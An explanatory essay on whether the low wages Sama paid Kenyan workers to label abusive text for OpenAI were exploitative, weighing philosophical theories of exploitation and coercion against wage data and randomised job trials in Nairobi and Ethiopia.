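# When are low wages exploitative? Kenyan data work, the worker's alternatives and the case of the paid rescue

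## What is the dispute about?

In moral philosophy, exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an employer can exploit workers who willingly accept a low wage and are better off for it. Since 2023 the argument has had a test case in Nairobi, where workers read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech so that OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, could build a tool to detect such text. OpenAI hired a contractor, Sama, which employed the workers. Sama is a San Francisco firm that sells data work, which means labelling, sorting and checking text, images and video for AI systems. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reported for TIME magazine that the labellers took home less than two dollars an hour for most of this work.

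The dispute is between two arguments. The first is that nobody forced the workers into the job, and they would presumably have gone elsewhere if they had had a better option. On this view, the job improved their lives by their own judgment, and an employer who does that for people does not exploit them.

The other argument is an analogy. A man is drowning, and the owner of the only boat within reach will rescue him only if he hands over his life savings. The man sensibly agrees, and he ends up far better off than if he had received no offer. Most people still think the boat owner did wrong. If they are right, the fact that workers agreed to a low wage and gained from it is not enough to show that their employer did nothing wrong.

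The analogy rules out one defence of the wage, but it does not show that Sama or OpenAI resembled the boat owner. A defender could still argue, for example, that the wage was fair, or that a person looking for work in Nairobi is not in the position of a drowning man.

John Locke discussed a case of this kind in *Venditio*, a short tract of 1695 summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001). A ship's captain in distress needs an anchor. If anchors usually sell for 100 pounds, Locke held, it is unjust to charge him 5,000 because he will have to pay it. But Locke saw nothing unjust in selling corn for more at Dunkirk, in a near famine, than at Ostend in normal times, so long as the buyers could afford it. He thought the just price was the going price in the place of sale, and that the wrong lay in charging one buyer more because of his distress. Both sides of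 the Kenyan dispute could quote him. A defender will say that Sama paid the going local wage, just as the corn merchant charged the going local price, while a critic will say that the workers' distress set the wage.

### The public exchange

Perrigo's article appeared on 18 January 2023, and people soon defended the wage. A comment in Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* called the lowest rate "terrible" for anyone in an industrialised country but "pretty decent" for Kenya, about what a secretary or schoolteacher earns there. A Kenyan writing in Gript, an Irish news site, argued that pay that looks like a pittance to Western readers can support one person or even a young family, and added, "I've seen people get by on way less." Sama has defended its pay as a fair wage for the region in CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to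 the future*. Its chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, answered critics on a TechTarget podcast by pointing to the more than 10,000 jobs the company had created in places like Kenya.

Critics also compared the wage with American pay. Quartz noted that it was less than a third of the US federal minimum of $7.25 an hour. Naftali Wambalo, a mathematics graduate who worked for Sama, objected to companies paying less because the work is done in Kenya. He told CBS News that a company should not take a job for which it would pay $30 in the United States and decide that "because you are Kenya, $2 is enough for you". Nerima Wako-Ojiwa, a Kenyan civil rights activist, told CBS News that the workforce is so large and so desperate that companies "could pay whatever and have whatever working conditions" and still fill the jobs.

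Wako-Ojiwa's remark and the defence both rest on the fact that the workers had few alternatives. The defenders take this to be why the job was a benefit, while Wako-Ojiwa thinks it allowed the employer to get away with the terms.

Commenters on forums made similar arguments in those months. One, thinking of Uganda, thought two dollars an hour was a pretty good wage for such work. Another replied that it was certainly better than nothing, but that the work was producing psychiatric patients in a country where they could not get good care. In another thread, somebody noted that the pay was above the Nairobi average. Someone answered that an employer ought to meet an acceptable standard, and that improving on what people had before is not the same as meeting it. The drowning man makes the same complaint in the case of the paid rescue.

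The Gript writer stressed context but also conceded that Sama could probably have paid more, suggested that perhaps only "a fair market" could find the right figure, and closed by doubting that this kind of work could have a fair wage at all. The workers' testimony also supports both sides. Sama dropped the OpenAI contract early, in 2022, and managers told staff that they did not want to expose them to such material again. One worker told Perrigo that the staff had replied, "for us, it was a way to provide for our families". Richard Mathenge, who later petitioned over the work, described the end of the contract in The Guardian's *‘It’s destroyed me completely’*. He and his colleagues felt "left without an income, while dealing on the other hand with serious trauma". The lost income supports the argument from choice, since it shows that losing the job hurt them, but the trauma is a reason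 to ask how much the job had harmed them.

On the whole, the workers want different terms. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid* (2025), which drew on a questionnaire answered by 81 data workers, found that they contest the conditions but do not reject the work. The researchers worked with a union of African data workers, so the sample may lean towards the discontented, though people who wanted the jobs gone would be unlikely to organise to improve them. The dispute has continued since the contract ended. Fairwork (2025), a project that scores companies on their treatment of workers, found that some conditions at Sama had improved in two years but that gaps remained, including on a living wage. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (404 Media, 2026) reported on the Data Labelers Association, through which Kenyan workers are now putting pressure on the whole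 industry.

### What "exploitation" means

Exploiting something can be innocent, as when a chess player exploits a weakness in an opponent's defence, but calling low wages exploitative is an accusation. On the standard view, as Berkey (2016) puts it in *The Exploitation of Work*, to exploit workers wrongfully is to wrongfully take advantage of their vulnerability in order to benefit from their labour. This definition doesn't say what makes the advantage-taking wrongful, so whether a case counts as exploitation depends on how we answer that question. Ordinary speakers seem to have a similar idea in mind. In *What exploitation is*, Ferguson (2026) found that the everyday meaning of the word centres on unfair advantage, often against a background of injustice. He concludes that theories which look only at who gets how much, or only at who has power over whom, are too narrow.

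Karl Marx's theory of exploitation is much wider. He held that capitalism exploits workers in so far as it forces them to sell their labour for less than the full value of what they produce. By that test, a comfortable programmer in California might count as exploited along with a labeller in Nairobi. The dispute over the Kenyan wage needs a test that could separate the two, or at least explain why the labeller's case troubles people so much more.

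An exploiter must gain from the person exploited, or at least try to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a senior doctor who humiliates medical students, which is abuse, and a hospital that works its interns long hours for low pay, which may be exploitation because the hospital gains. For the same reason, a company does not exploit unemployed people it never hires. They may be worse off than its badly paid workers, yet only the workers can complain that the company exploits them.

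Some exploitation, such as slavery, plainly harms its victims, leaving them worse off than they were and worse off than they had a right to be. In mutually beneficial exploitation, the exploited person consents and ends up better off than with no deal. The drowning man is one example, and another is the encyclopedia's hiker, lost in the desert, who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. Unlike slavery, these cases need a theory to explain why they are wrong, because the usual explanations, injury and lack of consent, don't apply.

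Coercion and deception often accompany exploitation, but they are separate wrongs. Coercion means threatening to make someone worse off unless they comply. The boat owner makes no such threat, since he did not put the man in the water and will row on if the man refuses. Whether rowing on is itself a kind of threat depends on whether he was obliged to help, and philosophers disagree about how to describe that case. Deception means misleading someone about what they are agreeing to. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, who also worked for Sama, told CBS News that she thought the company had hired her to translate, and that she ended up reviewing footage of dismembered bodies. If that is what happened, she has a complaint whatever the wage, and the argument from choice is weaker in her case because she did not choose the job she got.

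### A worker, an employer and four dollars

Suppose a worker would take a certain job for $1 an hour but no less, because selling vegetables would leave her about as well off. That $1 is her *reservation wage*, the lowest wage she would accept given her alternatives. Suppose also that an hour of her work is worth $5 to the employer after all other costs. Any wage between $1 and $5 then leaves both of them better off than no deal. Their total gain, which economists call the *surplus*, is $4 an hour. (Marx's "surplus value" is a different notion, tied to his theory that labour is the source of value.) At a wage of *w* dollars, the worker gains *w* − 1 and the employer gains 5 − *w*, so the wage divides the surplus without changing its size.

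| Hourly wage | Worker's gain | Employer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $0.00 | $4.00 |
| $1.50 | $0.50 | $3.50 |
| $3.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $4.50 | $3.50 | $0.50 |

The argument from choice holds equally well in the second row and the last. She would accept either $1.50 or $4.50, and she would gain either way. Her consent therefore shows that the wage is somewhere in the range, but not whether it is in a fair part of it.

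The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that an unequal split of the gains cannot explain the unfairness in every case. Its example of such a split is an employer who gains $10 an hour from a worker and pays her $3, knowing that she needs $2 to survive. The employer gets $7 of the surplus and she gets $1. The lost hiker, however, gets the much larger share of the gains, because she pays $1,000 and keeps her life, and the price still looks like extortion. The same is true of the drowning man.

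All the gains in the table are gains over no deal. A *baseline* is the situation one compares with a deal to decide whether the deal helps, harms or wrongs someone. Changing the baseline changes the verdict even if the deal stays the same. When no deal is the baseline, a given wage looks more generous the worse the worker's alternatives are. Suppose the vegetable trade collapses and her reservation wage falls to 25 cents. Her wage is still $1.50, so she has no more to spend, but her gain from the job has risen from 50 cents an hour to $1.25. The employer could now cut her pay to 50 cents and she would still accept. A defender could still say truthfully that the job made her better off.

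Deception can also make the deal a loss for the worker. Suppose she would label photographs of cars for $1 an hour but would want $3 to label descriptions of child abuse. If the employer promises her the cars, gives her the descriptions of abuse and pays $1.50, she loses $1.50 an hour by her own reckoning. The deal is then not mutually beneficial, so the defence from choice fails on its own terms.

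### Three questions

Much of the public dispute was about what to compare the wage with, though few people described it that way. Windows Central compared it with a Kenyan teacher's pay, Quartz with the American minimum wage, and Wambalo with what the same company would pay for the same task at home. In the argument from choice, the comparison is with not having the job. Each comparison is accurate, but they support different conclusions about the wage, so anyone judging whether it was fair has to explain which comparison is relevant and why.

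The dispute is also about who made the workers' alternatives poor. The boat owner in the story came upon a man already in the water. If he had pushed the man in, or bought up every other boat on the shore, we would judge his price differently and might say he owed the rescue for nothing. Wako-Ojiwa complained to CBS News that when Kenyans push for more protection, many of the companies shut down and move to a neighbouring country. If that is so, the companies found the workers in a weak bargaining position and are also weakening it further. How much they weaken it, and whether that is enough to matter, is partly a question of fact.

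The hardest question is whether a company that may offer people nothing may also offer them little. OpenAI had no obvious duty to send any work to Nairobi. Had it sent none, the workers would have been left with their next best option, and hardly anyone would have accused it of wronging them. It sent some, at a wage they preferred to that option. The puzzle is how this could be wrong if sending no work, which would have been worse for them, was allowed. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* presents this as a way of arguing that such deals are not wrong, and philosophers call one version of it the nonworseness claim. The boat owner cannot use this argument so easily, because most people think he was not allowed to let the man drown.

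## What were the Kenyan workers paid, and what would they have had otherwise?

The argument from choice depends on how the job compared with what the workers would have done without it. Journalists have documented the wage in some detail. The alternatives are harder to establish, because nobody can observe the same person both with a job and without it. But before the OpenAI contracts, economists ran an experiment at Sama that gives a fairly good idea of what the company's ordinary jobs were worth to the people who applied for them.

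### The OpenAI contracts

Software can learn to recognise abusive text if people first label many examples of it by hand. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama for this labelling in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, and began sending passages to Nairobi that November. Perrigo found that Sama put about three dozen workers on the project, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Workers told him they had to read and label 150 to 250 of them in a nine-hour shift, which leaves between two and four minutes for each. Sama said the number was 70, or nearly eight minutes each. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets.

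The four workers Perrigo interviewed all said the job had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions of something he had read. Sama offered counselling, but the four said that sessions were rare and unhelpful because of the pressure to keep up their output. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support, and that it had understood workers could turn down any assignment without a penalty. The four accounts show that the work harmed some people, but they can't establish how many, because four out of three dozen is a small sample and those who agree to talk to a journalist may be the ones with the most to complain about.

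In February 2022 Sama also began a pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Within weeks Sama cancelled all its work for the company. Sama said OpenAI had added some illegal categories of image to its instructions after the pilot began. Sama delivered its last batch of labelled text in March, eight months before the contracts were due to end. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects at Sama, and the others lost their jobs.

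### What the labellers took home

Most of the labellers were "agents", the most junior grade. Sama paid them a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month, which Perrigo converted to $170. They also got a bonus of about $70 a month because the material was explicit, and commission if they met targets for speed and accuracy. He calculated that an agent took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' work, could take home up to $2 an hour. Perrigo had seen payslips and internal documents from both companies, so he didn't have to rely only on the workers' memories for these figures.

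Of these figures, the $70 bonus comes closest to a price for reading the worst of the text. It added about 40% to an agent's basic salary. A typical month at Sama was 22 nine-hour shifts, so the bonus came to roughly 35 cents an hour.

Sama gave a higher range for the project, from $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but declined to say which jobs paid the top rate. It said OpenAI's fee also covered team leaders, so the top rate may have been theirs.

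The two ranges may differ at the bottom because of the exchange rate. Perrigo's conversion of the basic salary implies a rate of 123 to 124 shillings to the dollar, the rate when his article appeared in January 2023. When the work began in November 2021, a dollar cost about 112 shillings. If he converted the hourly figures the same way, his $1.32 would have been worth about $1.46 at the earlier rate, which is Sama's figure. This is a guess from the arithmetic, but if it is right, the two sides agree on what the lowest-paid labeller received in shillings and disagree mainly about the top of the range.

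OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, a rate that Perrigo took from the contracts and CBS News later confirmed from documents it obtained. This was six to nine times what the labellers took home. Sama responded that the fee had to cover all its costs, including premises, benefits and the salaries of analysts and team leaders.

The number of hours OpenAI paid for is less clear. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 would cover 16,000 hours. Three dozen people working full-time would work those hours in about ten weeks, yet the work lasted about four months and the contracts were meant to run for much longer. OpenAI later put the contracts' value at only about $150,000 because they had ended early. Perhaps the teams were smaller for part of the time, or the labellers also worked on other projects. Sama may also have billed OpenAI for only some of the hours they worked. In that case, Sama received less than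 $12.50 per hour worked, and the gap between its price and its wages was narrower than the usual comparison suggests.

### Minimum wages and a living wage

Kenya's minimum wage varies by occupation and place, so the same pay can look generous or illegal depending on which minimum it is compared with. Perrigo compared the labellers with receptionists in Nairobi, whose minimum at the time was $1.52 an hour. An agent who took home $1.32 to $1.44 was below that, but part of the gap is due to tax, because Perrigo gave the labellers' pay after tax and a legal minimum is normally stated before tax.

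*Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) uses a much lower minimum wage. It reports that average pay at Sama's Nairobi office was $301 a month, including benefits, or about 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage. That implies a minimum of around $120 a month. The OpenAI agents' basic salary and bonus came to about $240 a month, twice that minimum. Defenders can therefore accurately say that Sama paid double the minimum wage, and critics that it paid less than the minimum for a receptionist, because they are using different minimums.

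A living wage is an estimate of what a worker needs to support a family at a decent standard, and it is usually well above the legal minimum. Sama's record is weaker on the living wage, which Fairwork's assessors still listed among the company's gaps in 2025.

Sama set its pay with local rather than American wages in mind. Its late founder, Leila Janah, said that paying substantially more than the local level would "distort local labor markets", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of a lawsuit against the company. BigDATAwire cites a 2018 BBC report estimating that about three quarters of Sama's Kenyan workers lived in Kibera, a Nairobi slum with unemployment of around 50%.

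### The trial at Sama

Sama began as a project to reduce poverty, and for years it offered evidence of success. According to *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026), the company told a meeting in New York in 2017 that its workers' incomes had risen fourfold after four years. Vota, who once promoted this kind of work as a way out of poverty, notes that when auditors examined the company's evidence in 2016, only 32% of the former workers they sampled had answered its follow-up survey. People who have done well may be more willing to answer.

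A before-and-after figure can also overstate what Sama added, because people tend to apply for a job or a training course when they are out of work, and many of them would have found work anyway. Measuring Sama's effect requires a comparison with similar people it did not hire.

Atkin and his colleagues, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up such a comparison with Sama. They divided 1,115 applicants for Sama's free training course into groups by lottery. Sama had recruited the applicants through organisations in Nairobi's low-income settlements. They were between 18 and 35 and had a secondary school certificate and good English. Their average age was 24, half were women, and about 60% were unemployed.

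The lottery gave 281 applicants nothing, and they served as the control group. Another 286 got a place on the course, which taught digital skills for five hours a day over ten days, but they got no help towards a job at Sama. The remaining 548 got the course and a referral to Sama's Nairobi office, though they still had to pass an interview and other checks to be hired. This group is larger because Sama won a big contract partway through and needed staff, so for three months it insisted that everyone who got the training also get a referral. The researchers allowed for this by comparing people who had enrolled in the same month.

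Interviewers telephoned the participants about 16 months and again about two and a half years after they enrolled. The table gives the results of the later survey, which reached roughly 85% of the control and referral groups and slightly fewer of those who got training alone.

| After about 2.5 years | Control group | Training only, compared with control | Training and referral, compared with control |
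|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly earnings | 13,440 shillings | +2,033 (could easily be chance) | +4,973 |
| Unemployed | 30% | −1 point (could easily be chance) | −10 points |
| Weekly hours of work | 27.3 | +0.7 (could easily be chance) | +6.0 |

The referral group earned 37% more than the control group, and its unemployment rate was about 10 percentage points lower. Women with a referral earned 60% more than women in the control group, while the difference among men was 26%. The first survey had also found higher earnings in the referral group, by about 30%, but it missed so many of that group, who were busy, that Atkin and colleagues advise caution about the result.

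Training alone did little. At 16 months, people who had only taken the course were, if anything, doing slightly worse than the control group. The researchers suspect that the course raised their hopes of a technical job without giving them a way to get one, so they held out for work that did not come. The men later took jobs in other industries and recovered, but the women did not. The benefit in the referral group seems to have come mainly from the job. The evidence for this is good but not overwhelming. At the second survey, an earnings gap as large as the one between the two trained groups would have occurred about 8 times in 100 by chance alone.

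Only about half of the referral group ever worked at Sama, and 37% were working there when interviewed. The table averages over everyone who got a referral, including those who never worked there, so it understates the job's effect on those who took it. If the whole gain went to the half who worked at Sama, it came to nearly 10,000 shillings a month each. The job's effect would be smaller if the training had some value of its own.

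People in the referral group also rated their lives about half a point higher on a ten-point scale, had more savings and relied less on money from relatives. When the pandemic reached Kenya in March 2020, the control group's incomes fell sharply while the referral group's held up, because Sama let people work from home. Leaving out everyone interviewed after that date makes little difference to the effect on earnings.

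### What the control group had instead

The control group shows what these applicants would have earned if Sama had turned them away. Two and a half years after applying, its members earned an average of 13,440 shillings a month (about $130), up from 3,686 when they applied. Their incomes had more than tripled without any help from Sama, so the company's old claim of a fourfold rise proves little about its effect on pay.

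This average includes the 30 per cent of the control group who had no work. If they earned nothing, the others must have averaged around 19,000 shillings a month, not far below the 21,000 basic salary that Sama later paid the OpenAI agents. The comparison is rough, because prices rose in the meantime and the agents also received bonuses. But it suggests that some of Sama's workers could have found another job at similar pay, while others would have had no job and so gained much more from Sama's wage.

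Much of the gain also came from working longer. In the referral group, average earnings were 37% higher and average hours 22% higher, so earnings per hour were only about 12% higher. Both averages include people without work, so this is not an estimate of anybody's hourly wage. Sama's advantage over the alternatives seems to have been steady full-time work more than high hourly pay. That advantage is no less valuable, since an unemployed person needs hours as much as a good rate.

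Working at Sama may also have helped people after they left. At the second survey, former Sama workers were still earning well above the control group. But people weren't chosen to leave by lottery, so those who left may have been the ones with the best prospects. Vota, who is critical of how development agencies handled Sama, still regards this as the best evidence that its jobs led some people to better ones.

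### What the trial cannot settle

The trial is about as good as evidence gets for the argument from choice. It is hard to argue, given its results, that Sama's ordinary jobs did nothing for the people who got them. But the trial is less informative about the Kenyan dispute, which is about a particular job at a particular wage.

Sama was a partner in the research and supplied the applicants, the course and the jobs. A lottery decided who got what, so the company would have had difficulty manufacturing the result. Its involvement matters more for what the study set out to measure, which was whether Sama's programme worked, not whether Sama could have paid more.

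The trial also covered different work. The jobs consisted mainly of tagging images and sorting data for clients such as Google and Walmart, and the researchers finished their paper in May 2021, six months before OpenAI sent its first passages. Drawing boxes around cars all day may well leave a person more satisfied with life than looking for work, but that doesn't show that reading about child abuse all day would, even at a slightly higher wage. The labellers' protest when Sama ended the contract suggests that many of them still thought the job worth having. But by then they had already suffered whatever harm the reading had done, and they were comparing the loss of the bonus with reading more of the same material.

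Most importantly for the dispute, the trial compared getting a chance of a job at Sama with not getting one. No group was given the same job at twice the pay, so the results don't show how the company and its workers should have divided the gains. They would look much the same whether the wage was fair or Sama could easily have afforded to double it. The trial shows that Sama usually paid more than people would otherwise have earned, but it did not measure their reservation wage, the lowest pay they would have accepted.

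A trial of this design also cannot show how many jobs Sama added to the city. If Sama had rejected one applicant, it would have hired another, so part of the referral group's gain may have come at the expense of people outside the study. Multiplying the gain by the number of Sama's staff could therefore overstate the company's contribution to Nairobi, though this is no criticism of Sama as an employer.

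### Factory jobs in Ethiopia

A similar experiment in Ethiopia had a much less encouraging result. For *The Impacts of Industrial and Entrepreneurial Work on Income and Health*, Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon (2018) worked with five companies, including a flower farm, a shoe factory and a textile factory, that had more applicants than vacancies. They assigned 947 applicants by lottery to a job offer, a grant of about $300 with some business training, or a control group.

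After about a year, the people with job offers were earning hardly more than the control group, because the factories gave them more hours than informal work did but paid less per hour. Most of them soon quit. They found the work unpleasant and dangerous, and each month of it raised the share of people with serious health problems by about one percentage point. The applicants seem to have known about the risks and to have used the factories as a stopgap while they looked for something better. The people who got the grant earned about a third more than the control group.

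The Ethiopian applicants chose the factory jobs freely and could leave, yet on average the choice brought them little money and some damage to their health. This is evidence against the assumption that a formal job in a poor country must beat the alternatives. Blattman has said publicly that he expected the jobs to be a clear improvement. Taking one could still be rational, because a job that people can take at short notice and drop again has some value even if it is no better than selling things in the street. But the fact that people accept a job is weak evidence that it makes their lives much better.

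The grant also shows that people's alternatives can change. A few hundred dollars gave people something better to do than factory work and halved the chance that they would later take a factory job. But *Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth* (2022), a five-year follow-up by Blattman, Dercon and Simon Franklin, found that earnings, occupations and health in the different groups had largely converged.

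The two trials' results differ partly because the jobs were different. Sama offered office work with health care and a pension, and it paid well for the neighbourhoods where the company recruited, while the Ethiopian factories paid less per hour than informal work. Sama's own trial is clearly the better guide to the OpenAI labellers on pay. The Ethiopian trial may be closer on health, because it followed people who took jobs that were bad for their health.

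### Conditions inside the job

*The poverty of ethical AI*, by James Muldoon, Callum Cant, Mark Graham and colleagues (2023), gives a bleaker account of working at Sama than the trial does. The researchers visited three of the company's offices in Kenya and Uganda and later interviewed staff online. They reported low wages, insecure contracts, tight discipline and cases of sexual harassment. They argue that competition for clients pushes companies like Sama to protect their margins at the expense of their social mission.

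These findings do not contradict the trial, because a job can pay more than the alternatives and still be insecure and leave workers vulnerable to a bad supervisor. A telephone survey of earnings and unemployment will pick up the higher pay but miss much of the rest. Interviews show what a workplace is like but not what the same people would have endured elsewhere, and informal work in Nairobi is also insecure. The questionnaire behind the 2025 supply-chain study has the same limitation as the interviews.

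The best evidence of psychological harm comes from the people who moderated Facebook for Sama between 2019 and 2023. Their work resembled the OpenAI project but involved images and video as well as text. In an earlier TIME investigation, *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (2022), Perrigo put the Kenyan moderators' take-home pay at about $1.46 an hour. Of the 185 former moderators who went to court, 144 volunteered for a psychiatric assessment. The head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi diagnosed all 144 with post-traumatic stress disorder and judged about four fifths of the cases severe, The Guardian reported in December 2024.

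People who are suing over an injury are more likely than their colleagues to have one, so these proportions can't be applied to all of Sama's moderators, let alone to the OpenAI labellers. But even if all the other moderators were well, 144 serious illnesses would be a lot of harm for one office. The wage figures leave this harm out. A worker who gains 5,000 shillings a month and then spends years unable to sleep or hold down a job is probably worse off overall, whatever she expected when she signed.

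The moderators' alternatives also varied. Many of Sama's staff had been unemployed before they took the work, but not all. Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, describes a moderator she calls Wabe, who had taught science to university students in his home country before he joined Sama. Within weeks of starting the job, he saw the faces of friends in the material he had to review.

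### The end of Sama

Sama depended heavily on a few large clients, especially Meta, which owns Facebook. Meta first hired Sama in 2017 to label data, and about 1,500 people did this work. Sama later moderated Facebook content as well. In January 2023, eight days before TIME published its account of the OpenAI contracts, Sama announced that it was leaving content moderation and cutting about 200 jobs. It continued its other data work.

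On 16 April 2026 Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended a major contract. Sama said it had tried and failed to keep the work (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). In November *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the whole company was winding down and selling its assets. In a letter to its creditors, Sama blamed lawsuits.

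Some of those suits are very large. In one, the claim comes to 120 million shillings for each claimant if they win in full (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). The dispute over harm has continued since the jobs ended. A week after the news of the liquidation, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, was asking for compensation for the workers and tighter rules for the outsourcing industry.

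Sama's pay scale is therefore historical, but other companies still send data work to Kenya through outsourcing firms and online platforms that hand out small tasks (SOMO, *Kenya*). Two years after the original scandal, Cockerell (2025), in *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work*, still described the workers as underpaid. Platform workers often earn by the task and wait unpaid between tasks, so an hourly rate like the one TIME worked out from Sama's payslips would be harder to calculate for them.

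The closure does not yet show whether the alternatives to Sama were worse, as defenders of the wage had said. More than a thousand people have been made redundant, but whether this left them badly off depends on what they did next. Vota points out that nobody has measured what happens when so many people with the same skills start looking for work in one city in the same month. In the trial, people left Sama one at a time, and some of them probably left because they had found something better.

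Sama's former staff also entered the job market at a bad time. *Kenyan companies cut jobs after 15-month hiring streak* (Ndege, 2026) reported that Kenyan companies cut jobs in May 2026 for the first time in 15 months. How these workers fare will not show exactly what an applicant in 2021 would have done if Sama had never made an offer, because any struggles will be partly due to so many of them entering a weak market at once, while their experience at Sama may have helped them find any good jobs they get. Some moderators also allege that a rival contractor had already blacklisted them.

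We can infer even less from the closure about whether Sama could have paid more. Most of the Nairobi jobs went when Meta withdrew its contract, and a client can withdraw from a contractor whether it pays well or badly. The closure therefore doesn't show that Sama was too fragile to afford higher wages, or that the critics and their lawyers destroyed the jobs they wanted to improve, although Sama itself blames the lawsuits. To know whether the labellers would have lost their jobs if Sama had paid them more in 2021, we would need to know what OpenAI was willing to pay and how much of the $12.50 Sama could spare.

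## Better off than what?

The Nairobi trial compared people who had a chance of a job at Sama with people who had none. Philosophers of exploitation also use several other baselines, and a worker whose job doubled her income can still be worse off by some of them. The question of which baseline to use comes from an older debate about coercion, in which philosophers tried to distinguish threats from offers.

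### Threats and offers

Roughly, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if he refuses, and an offer is a proposal to make him better off if he agrees. Both definitions need a baseline, and the American philosopher Robert Nozick suggested two in his 1969 essay "Coercion". Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, explains that by Nozick's test a proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of someone's action considerably worse than in the normal course of events, or than in the course of events that morality requires. A highwayman who demands a traveller's money or his life makes a threat by either baseline, because the traveller would normally have kept both and had a right to both.

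Nozick also described a case in which the two comparisons give different results. A slave owner beats his slave every day. One day he proposes to skip the beating if the slave will do a disagreeable task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beatings and no slavery. Nozick thought the baseline should be whichever the recipient prefers. The slave would rather be free than have an ordinary day, so Nozick concluded that the owner was threatening him. An addict, by contrast, may prefer the normal course of events. If his dealer suddenly demands a favour on top of the usual $20, the addict compares this with getting his dose for $20, even if morality requires the dealer to sell him nothing.

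Alan Wertheimer developed the idea in his 1987 book *Coercion*. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a university course handout on the book, lists three ways of setting the baseline. The statistical test uses what would predictably happen to the person if the proposer did not intervene. The moral test uses what the person has a right to. The phenomenological test uses how the proposal looks or feels to them.

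Suppose the boat owner tells the drowning man, "I will save you for $10,000." Without the boat, the man drowns. If he accepts, he is $10,000 poorer but alive, so the proposal is an offer by the statistical test. But if the boat owner has a duty to save him for free, the man has a right to be rescued and keep his money. The proposal leaves him worse off than that whether he accepts or refuses, so it is a threat by the moral test. If the boat owner has no duty to save him, the proposal is not a threat by that test.

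Wertheimer called a proposal of this kind an "exploitative offer", meaning one that leaves a person better off than he is but worse off than he morally should be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he thought that several baselines were useful and that which one to use depended on what was at issue. He noted, for instance, that pressure that makes a confession invalid may not be enough to excuse a crime committed under it.

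### Six baselines for one wage

Take a woman who makes $120 a month from odd jobs. A firm offers her $200 a month to label images, and she accepts. One could compare her new job with at least six situations.

The simplest baseline is her situation before the offer, when she had $120. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* describes this kind of baseline as typical of the accounts of coercion that followed Nozick's essay. Anyone who defends a wage by saying that the workers used to be unemployed relies on it. It is easy to observe, but it has the same weakness as Sama's old before-and-after figures, which included gains that would have come without the company.

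A second possibility is what someone in her position could normally expect, as in Nozick's first comparison and Wertheimer's statistical test. If most of her neighbours do odd jobs year after year, this is also $120. Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, objected to using the normal course of events to identify threats. *Coercion* (2026), a handout from the same course, explains that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they were, but has only made them a worse offer. By the same reasoning, a firm that used to pay $220 does not threaten a new applicant by offering $200.

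Frankfurt proposed comparing the result with what would have happened if the proposer had not intervened. The handout calls this the "subtraction baseline", and for a wage it is the no-deal baseline. Zimmerman also prefers a similar comparison, with what the person could have done for himself if nobody had made the proposal. If a rival firm was about to offer the woman $170 a month, her no-deal baseline is $170, although she was living on $120 when the offer came.

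The other approach uses a moralised baseline, such as what she would have had if this employer had met its duties. Defenders of this version include Berkey, who thinks well-off firms have a duty to benefit people vulnerable enough to accept very bad terms, and that a firm exploits workers when it fails in this duty and profits from their vulnerability. Suppose the firm's duty, whatever its source, is to offer her fair terms, and that fair terms would be $300.

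Another version uses what she would have had in a just economy. In Hillel Steiner's theory, for example, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an employer exploits a worker if, because of an earlier injustice, the employer gains more from the deal and the worker gains less than they otherwise would have. The economist John Roemer applied a similar idea to whole classes, asking whether a group would be better off if it withdrew from society and took certain assets with it. Feudal serfs would take their own labour and land, while workers under capitalism would take an equal share of society's transferable property. Ferguson (2013), in *The Paradox of Exploitation*, starts from the worker's actual alternatives and adjusts them for any violation of property rights that made them worse and has not been put right. In the invented case, suppose the government unjustly bans trade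 unions, and she would earn $260 if workers could bargain freely.

This firm owes her more than she would earn in a just economy. That is possible because an employer can owe more than the going rate, even a just one, for example if it has promised to pay more.

The last comparison is with the best offer the firm could have afforded. Suppose a month of her work is worth $430 to the firm after all its other costs, so that it breaks even at that wage. The philosopher Joe Horton comes closest to defending this baseline. As Berkey reports his argument, a firm that gave up everything it gained from a deal would be no worse off than if it had never made one, so a duty to do so would not be very demanding. Berkey suggests that the duty might be weaker, so that a factory owner who could make $200,000 a year might have to settle for $100,000 and spend the rest on the workers. Philosophers who think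 low wages are unfair tend to treat what a firm can afford as a limit on what it owes. They typically allow that an employer who could not pay more and stay in business does not wrongfully exploit anyone.

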